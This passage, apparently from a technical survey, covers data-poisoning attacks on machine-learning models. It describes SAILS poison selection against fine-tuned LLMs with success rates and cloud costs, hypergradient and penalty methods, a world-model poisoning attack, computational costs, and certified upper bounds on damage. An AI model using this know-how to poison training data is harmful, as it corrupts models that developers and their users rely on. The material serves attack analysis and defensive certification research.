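The predictor takes only text as input, so the attacker doesn't need the victim model's weights or gradients. Muhamed and colleagues also attacked Kimi-K2.5, a trillion-parameter model, through a commercial fine-tuning service. With 200 fine-tuning runs, SAILS reached 72%, while random sets averaged 16% and the best random set reached 46%. The advantage was smaller in a simulated shopping task, where SAILS reached 91% and the best of 750 random sets reached 84%.

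A predictor trained on small fine-tuning runs also worked for larger ones. In the full versions of the three main tests, it chose sets with an average success of 69%, compared with 49% for the strongest influence method and 28% for random sets. Transfer between victim models was less consistent. Sets chosen for LLaMA-3-8B beat random sets on six of nine other models in two tests, but only four of nine in the third.

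The measurements also depend on how the victim trains. For the main tests, Muhamed and colleagues trained on the whole dataset at every step so that the same poison would always give the same result. When they doubled the amount of clean data, the attack success rate fell to 0% under this procedure, but with ordinary random batches the same poison reached a success rate of up to 71% for some seeds. Deterministic training makes the search easier, but a single deterministic run may not reveal a serious vulnerability.

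A motivated attacker could afford the search. One of the smaller tests took about 76 GPU-hours, and Muhamed and colleagues estimate that such a search would cost roughly $75 to $150 in the cloud. They did not test SAILS against active defences or require the poison to avoid detection. They also did not study poison in pre-training data, where each evaluation would take far more computation. Their paper appeared in September 2026, and no other group has yet confirmed its results.

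## Convergence and computational cost compared

The regret bound for SAILS covers only the poison sets that its predictor has scored. Optimisation theory offers guarantees about the search itself for attacks that follow a hypergradient, but these guarantees require the inner problem to have a single, stable solution. This condition holds for regularised linear and logistic regression but usually not for neural networks.

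### Guarantees when the inner problem is convex

*Bilevel Optimization with a Lower-level Contraction* studies training procedures in which every step brings any two sets of weights closer together. If $\Phi(w)$ denotes the weights after one training step from $w$, the condition is

$$\|\Phi(w) - \Phi(w')\| \le q\,\|w - w'\|, \qquad q < 1$$

A step with this property is a contraction. Gradient descent with a small enough learning rate is a contraction if the training loss is smooth and strongly convex. Training then reaches the same weights from any starting point, and under mild smoothness conditions the hypergradient exists for every allowed poison.

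The attacker still has to stop training at some point and solve the linear system with the Hessian approximately. Let $e_w$ be the distance between the attacker's weights and the fully trained ones, and $e_s$ the error in the solution of the linear system. The error in the hypergradient is then at most

$$c_1 e_w + c_2 e_s + c_3 e_w e_s$$

More training therefore gives a more accurate hypergradient. The constants depend on the smoothness of the problem, and $c_1$ contains a term that grows as $1/(1-q)^2$. With a learning rate of 0.1, $q$ is 0.999 in a direction with a curvature of 0.01. This factor is then a million, so the guarantee can be too weak to be useful even for a convex model.

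The regression example with clean points (1, 1) and (2, 2) and a poisoned point at (1, −2) behaves much better. There $q$ is 0.4, and the exact hypergradient is 2.5. These are the errors if the attacker applies the implicit formula before training has finished:

| Training steps | Error in the weight | Implicit hypergradient | Error in the hypergradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 3.03 | 0.53 |
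| 2 | 0.080 | 2.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.032 | 2.60 | 0.10 |

The error in the hypergradient stays at about three times the error in the weight, so the two errors shrink together. Unrolling the same three steps gave 2.23, which is further from the exact value.

Next comes the outer loop. Suppose the outer objective is $\beta$-smooth and the attacker takes $S$ projected steps of size $1/\beta$, with an error of $\delta_s$ in the hypergradient at step $s$. Let $G_s$ be the move that an exact projected step would make, divided by the step size. $G_s$ is zero only at a stationary point. The paper proves that

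$$\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s} \|G_s\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{8\beta\Delta}{S} + \frac{10}{S}\sum_s \delta_s^2$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap between the starting value of the objective and the best possible value. The first term vanishes as the attacker takes more steps. The second vanishes only if the hypergradient errors shrink as well. If every error equals $\delta$, the theorem can't guarantee a $G_s$ smaller than about $3.2\,\delta$, however long the search runs.

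The theorem applies to an average over the steps, so at least one version of the poison must be nearly stationary, but it may not be the last one. A stationary point can also be a poor attack, like the minor peak near $x = -0.85$ in the regression example.

The same paper bounds the number of training examples the attacker must process to bring the average of $\|G_s\|^2$ below $\epsilon$. The bound grows as $1/\epsilon^2$ with random batches and roughly as $1/\epsilon$ with the full dataset. It grows much faster with $\kappa = 1/(1-q)$. For random batches, it grows as $\kappa^{16}$, or as $\kappa^9$ under a stronger assumption, so doubling $\kappa$ multiplies it by 65,536 or 512. These bounds guarantee that the search will eventually succeed, but they can't be used to estimate how long an attack takes.

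### A poisoning test that meets the conditions

The paper's poisoning experiment uses a linear classifier for the ten MNIST digits with a small penalty on the weights, so the inner problem is strongly convex. The attacker may alter 9,000 of the 45,000 training images, changing each by a length of at most 5, or about 0.18 per pixel if spread evenly. The attacker maximises the loss on 15,000 validation images.

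The experiment compared six methods with the same budget of two million single-example gradients and Hessian-vector products. It tried 200 random settings for each method and kept the one that gave the lowest validation accuracy. Some methods used a warm start, which begins each training run from the weights reached in the previous one. All but one of the six methods used random batches of 90 images for training.

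| Method | Training steps per poison update | Steps on the linear system | Warm start | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StochBiO | 418 | 2,477 | Weights only | 76.8% |
| Amigo | 155 | 155 | Weights and linear system | 78.0% |
| BSGM (the paper's method) | 287 | 287 | None | 78.1% |
| ALSET†, full dataset | 1 | 1 | Weights and linear system | 83.0% |
| ALSET† | 1 | 1 | Weights and linear system | 90.8% |
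| ALSET | 1 | 85 | Weights only | 90.9% |

The paper doesn't give the accuracy without poison. Logistic regression reached about 92% on clean MNIST images in tests by Lu and colleagues, so the two weakest methods probably lowered accuracy very little.

Accurate hypergradients were worth the extra computation here. With 287 steps of each kind and batches of 90, BSGM had enough compute for fewer than 40 updates to the poison. The two weakest methods took a single training step on one small batch, so they could make more updates but did much less damage. The full-dataset version of ALSET† also took a single training step, but it used all 45,000 images each time, which limited it to at most about 22 updates. It still did far better than the version with random batches, so noise in the gradients seems to explain much of the failure.

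The three best methods all have convergence guarantees, but their final accuracies differ, and changing the settings mattered more than changing the method. The ten best settings for StochBiO averaged 80.0% accuracy, about three points above its best result. An attacker who tried more settings might find a stronger attack.

### An inner problem with two minima

Without convexity, a tiny change to the poison can send training to a completely different solution. Consider a model with one weight and the training loss

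$$L_{\text{train}}(w) = \tfrac{1}{4}(w^2 - 1)^2 - z w$$

where $z$ is the poison. With $z = 0$ there are two equally good minima, at −1 and 1. Setting the gradient to zero gives $w^3 - w = z$, and differentiating this equation gives the implicit derivative:

$$\frac{dw^*}{dz} = \frac{1}{3w^{*2} - 1}$$

Suppose the victim starts training at $w = -1$ and follows the slope downhill in small steps. The trained weight then depends on the poison as follows:

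| Poison $z$ | Trained weight | Implicit derivative |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.000 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | −0.879 | 0.76 |
| 0.3 | −0.786 | 1.17 |
| 0.384 | −0.600 | 12.5 |
| 0.39 | 1.156 | 0.33 |

As $z$ rises, the left minimum moves to the right and becomes shallower. It disappears when $z$ passes 0.385, and the solution jumps from −0.577 to 1.155.

The derivative does not show where the weight will land. Extrapolating from the slope at $z = 0$, moving the weight from −1 to 1 would take a poison of 4, but a poison just above 0.385 is enough. Extrapolating from $z = 0.384$ to 0.39 gives a weight of −0.525, but training ends at 1.156. An attacker who relied on these slopes could easily underestimate the effect of a small budget.

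The initial weight matters just as much. A victim who starts at 1 stays near 1 without any poison. The formal bilevel problem assumes that the victim finds the global minimum, which is the right-hand one for every positive $z$. But training from −1 stays on the left until $z$ reaches 0.385. For $z$ between 0 and 0.385, an attacker could solve the formal problem perfectly and still mispredict the weight learned by a victim who starts at −1.

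The example also produces exploding gradients. The implicit derivative grows without limit as $z$ approaches 0.385, because the curvature it divides by falls to zero. Unrolling also has problems just past this value. With $z = 0.39$ and a learning rate of 0.1, the weight moves very slowly through the region where the minimum used to be. It has only reached about −0.60 after 100 steps, so the attack would appear to have failed if the simulation were truncated there. By step 400 the weight has settled at 1.156. If the victim stopped training as the weight passed zero, the derivative of the final weight with respect to $z$ would be over 1,000.

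A deep network has far more directions in which this can happen. Engstrom and colleagues found infinite hypergradients in ordinary training and note that earlier researchers had met similar problems even in very small training runs. With their smoother training procedure, such jumps hinder the search less, but the inner problem is still non-convex.

Crude approximations hide the instability instead of resolving it. Liao and colleagues describe a common shortcut that replaces the inverse Hessian with the first few terms of the series

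$$H^{-1} = \sum_{j=0}^{\infty} (I - H)^j$$

At $z = 0.384$ the curvature is 0.08, so the true inverse is 12.5. The first ten terms of the series add up to 7.1, and the first term alone, which is the approximation behind one-step unrolling, gives 1. These smaller values make the search more stable, but they don't indicate that the solution is about to jump.

### Penalty methods that avoid second derivatives

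Another family of methods does without the Hessian. The attacker treats the weights as free variables alongside the poison and adds a constraint that forces them to be a solution of the training problem:

$$L_{\text{train}}(x_p, w) - \min_{w'} L_{\text{train}}(x_p, w') \le 0$$

The minimum on the left is the value function, the lowest training loss that the victim could reach with this poison. The constraint holds only if $w$ reaches it too. To turn the constraint into a penalty, the attacker runs some training steps to get approximate best weights $\hat w$ and then maximises

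$$L_{\text{val}}(w) - c\,\big[L_{\text{train}}(x_p, w) - L_{\text{train}}(x_p, \hat w)\big]$$

for a large constant $c$. The attacker can hold $\hat w$ fixed when differentiating with respect to the poison, because at a minimum a small change in the weights doesn't affect the loss to first order. Ordinary gradients are therefore enough.

In the regression example with the poison at (1, −2), the trained weight $\hat w$ is 0.5. With $c = 10$, the best $w$ for this objective is 0.4, and the resulting slope for the poison is 2.9. With $c = 100$, $w$ is 0.492 and the slope is 2.54, close to the exact hypergradient of 2.5. A larger penalty gives a more accurate slope but makes the objective steeper and harder to optimise.

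BOME, which did less damage than K-FAC in the earlier poisoning test, uses the value-function constraint and adjusts the penalty's strength during the search. Liao and colleagues are unsure how well this family of methods scales, because the reformulated problem often has extra variables and constraints.

Multiple minima are still a problem when the attacker uses penalties. In the two-minimum example with $z = 0.2$, the left minimum has a loss of 0.19 and the right one −0.21, so the left minimum violates the constraint by 0.40. But an attacker who looks for $\hat w$ by training from the left will find the left minimum again and measure a violation of zero.

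*Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (Hu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) uses a method based on BOME to attack world models, which predict how an environment will respond to an agent's actions. The agent uses these predictions to plan. The attacker alters the model's fine-tuning data to make the agent plan badly.

They split the attack into two stages because differentiating through both the fine-tuning and the planning would take too much computation:

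1. Search for a harmful world model that stays close to the clean one. The inner problem here is the agent's choice of behaviour under that model, and the BOME-style method handles it with first-order gradients.
2. Alter the fine-tuning data so that their gradient points from the clean model towards the harmful one. This is the cosine matching of Witches' Brew, with an extra penalty that keeps the changes inconspicuous.

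In the main tests, the victim fine-tuned on 5,000 recorded state transitions, of which the attacker could alter 500. Poisoning lowered the agent's average total reward from 637 to 478 for a simulated running dog and from 868 to 775 for a walking humanoid. Installing the harmful model directly, which the attacker can't do by poisoning, lowered it to 270 for the dog and 307 for the humanoid.

These gaps arise because the attacker chooses the harmful model without considering how easily data can produce it. Solving each stage perfectly could therefore still give a poor solution to the whole problem. The optimised attack also did not always do the most damage. In a simulated pushing task, poison made from random perturbations reduced the score more. Hu and colleagues chose settings that favour stealth for these tests, and weaker stealth requirements produced larger drops. Jointly optimising the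 two stages remains future work.

### Semi-derivatives for models with constraints

A constrained learner can be convex and still have no hypergradient at some points. As the poison changes, a constraint can start or stop affecting the solution, and the trained parameters then change direction abruptly. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) study this problem in intelligent transport systems (ITS) in *Model-Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks against ITS Applications with Provable Convergence*. For example, a model that predicts queues at a junction may be constrained by the shortest and longest times a traffic light can stay green.

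In the example, the data is a single number $x$ and the learner has one parameter $y$. The learner minimises $y$ subject to $y \ge x$ and $y \ge -x$, so the solution is $y = |x|$. The attacker maximises $x + 2y$ for $x$ between −1 and 1. This objective has a kink at $x = 0$, so it has no gradient there, but the attacker can still compute its rate of change in each direction. Moving right raises the objective by 3 per unit and moving left raises it by 1 per unit, so right is the better choice.

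These one-sided slopes are semi-derivatives. If $w^*(x)$ is the trained solution and $v$ is a direction in which to change the data, the semi-derivative is

$$Dw^*(x)(v) = \lim_{t \downarrow 0} \frac{w^*(x + tv) - w^*(x)}{t}$$

To calculate it, the attacker solves a small auxiliary problem with a quadratic approximation of the training loss and linear approximations of the constraints. Inequality constraints with a positive multiplier must still hold with equality, while those that hold with equality but have a zero multiplier may become slack. The group equations for support vector machines rely on similar conditions but assume that no point changes group.

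Wang and colleagues repeatedly choose the data change that brings the model closest to a target. They give conditions under which the model converges to any target that some allowed data could produce, and they illustrate the method with a simulated attack on an SVM that detects lane changes. The method requires a locally unique solution that changes at a limited rate as the data change. This allows kinks like the one in $|x|$ but rules out jumps like the one in the two-minimum example, so semi-derivatives extend the theory to constrained convex models but not to neural networks in general.

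### Time and memory

The table compares the computation needed for one attack step, which is one update to the poison or, for retraining, one candidate tested. A model has $p$ parameters, or $d$ features for linear regression, and training takes $T$ steps. REPLAY divides each stretch of training into $k$ segments.

| Method | Time per attack step | Memory | Training runs per attack step | Guarantee |
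|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed form | About $d^3$ operations, or $d^2$ for one added point | $d^2$ numbers | None | Exact weights; a global optimum in special cases |
| Implicit differentiation | Training plus one Hessian-vector product per solver iteration | A few vectors of length $p$ | 1, or part of one with a warm start | Approaches a stationary point if the inner problem is strongly convex and smooth |
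| Unrolling | $T$ steps forwards and $T$ backwards | $T$ vectors of length $p$ | 1, often shortened | Exact hypergradient for those $T$ steps |
| REPLAY | Repeated training plus $T$ steps backwards | About $k \log_k T$ training states | $1 + \log_k T$ | Exact hypergradient for that run |
| Gradient matching | Second derivatives for the poisoned examples only | A few vectors of length $p$ | None, after training one clean model | None for the victim's final prediction |
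| Search by retraining | One complete run per candidate | As for ordinary training | 1 | A true result for that run; no global optimum |

The memory column excludes the memory needed for an ordinary training step. The entry for unrolling also assumes that the attacker differentiates one training step at a time. Engstrom and colleagues point out that applying automatic differentiation directly to the whole training run stores the result of every operation, which takes terabytes even for a small MNIST model.

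A network with 10 million parameters shows how much the choice matters. At 4 bytes each, the parameters take up 40 megabytes:

- The full Hessian has $10^{14}$ entries and needs 400 terabytes. Conjugate gradient avoids building it and keeps only a handful of vectors, or a few hundred megabytes.
- Unrolling 1,000 training steps with plain gradient descent means storing 1,000 parameter vectors, which takes 40 gigabytes.
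- REPLAY with $k = 2$ stores about 20 states, or 0.8 gigabytes, and needs about 11 training runs.

With the optimiser Adam, each state is three times as large, so unrolling would need 120 gigabytes and REPLAY 2.4.

At this size, time is the bigger problem. If one training run takes a minute, 100 attack steps with $k = 2$ take more than 18 hours, not counting the backward passes. Setting $k = 32$ raises storage to 64 states, or about 2.6 gigabytes, but cuts the work to three runs per step, or about five hours in total. Minimizing memory use is therefore rarely the best choice unless the model is very large.

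The total computation for an attack also depends on how many steps it needs. Gradient matching can run thousands of updates because none of them involves training, while an attack that retrains the model for each candidate can test only hundreds. Running times from different papers are hard to compare because the attacks stop after different numbers of steps and run on different hardware.

For implicit differentiation, a curvature estimate that uses fewer resources can help more than additional solver iterations. On the 2018 language model BERT, Liao and colleagues found that K-FAC, one such estimate, needed only slightly more memory than a method that ignores curvature, and less than conjugate gradient. They tested it on cleaning training data rather than poisoning it, but the hypergradient calculation is the same.

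### Upper bounds as a test of optimality

A local search can't show how close its attack is to the best one. The attacker also needs a certificate, which is a proven upper limit on the damage. The maximum damage then lies between that of the best attack found and this limit. The dual problem that Li and colleagues used for a single regression point leaves no gap between the two, but the gap is usually wide for neural networks.

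Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, calculate such limits for models trained by gradient descent. Instead of examining every poisoned dataset, they construct a region $\Theta$ that contains every set of weights that training could produce. If $J$ is the attacker's objective and $M(D)$ denotes the weights from training on a dataset $D$, then

$$\max_{D \text{ allowed}} J\big(M(D)\big) \;\le\; \max_{w \in \Theta} J(w)$$

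The inequality holds because $\Theta$ includes all the reachable weights. It may be loose because $\Theta$ usually includes many others.

The fastest version stores a lower and an upper limit for each weight. At every training step, it calculates the range of possible gradients and widens the limits accordingly. Its overhead is typically less than twofold compared with ordinary training.

The regression example shows how quickly such limits can become loose. The poisoned point has an input of 1 and a response between −2 and 1, and training starts at $w = 0$ with a learning rate of 0.1.

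| Training steps | Weights that poison can really produce | Interval bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 to 0.600 | 0.300 to 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.420 to 0.840 | 0.240 to 1.020 |
| 3 | 0.468 to 0.936 | −0.072 to 1.476 |

After three steps, the worst error on the clean points is 1.42, but the certificate guarantees only that it is at most 5.75. After ten steps, the true range is still about 0.5 wide, but the interval is more than 50 wide.

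The intervals grow because the calculation ignores the link between a weight and its gradient. A high weight produces a gradient that lowers it, but the interval method combines the highest weight with the gradient of the lowest one. Each step therefore multiplies the interval's existing width by $1 + \eta H$, whereas real training multiplies differences between weights by $1 - \eta H$. The intervals grow even when training is convex, which is a condition that makes hypergradients reliable.

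The bounds are also loose because, if the attacker may alter $n$ examples, the method picks the worst $n$ separately for each weight, although a real attacker has to use the same examples for all of them. Sosnin and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds can be vacuous, meaning that they rule nothing out. They often needed larger batches or fewer passes through the data to get meaningful guarantees. Multi-class classification with its usual loss gives weaker bounds than regression or two-class classification.

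A tighter version passes the whole training run to a mixed-integer solver, which accounts for how the weights and the poison depend on each other. But a network with two layers of 100 neurons, trained for 100 steps on batches of 100 examples, requires about two million binary variables. Solving such problems exactly is NP-hard, so no known method is efficient in every case. The search for the worst label flips, described at the start, faced the same difficulty even with a single-layer model.

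Between these extremes, the attacker or defender can replace products of unknowns with linear limits, or restrict the solver to the most recent training steps. Each simplification keeps the upper bound valid but makes it looser.

Certificates have one advantage over hypergradients in that they can't miss a jump in the trained weights. In the two-minimum example, a valid region for every $z$ from 0 to 0.39 must include weights near 1.156, even though every slope measured from the left suggests a gradual change. But this guarantee covers only a victim who starts at −1. Sosnin and colleagues likewise fix the initial weights and the order of the data, so their certificates limit the damage for only one training run. A victim with a different random seed could end up outside the region.
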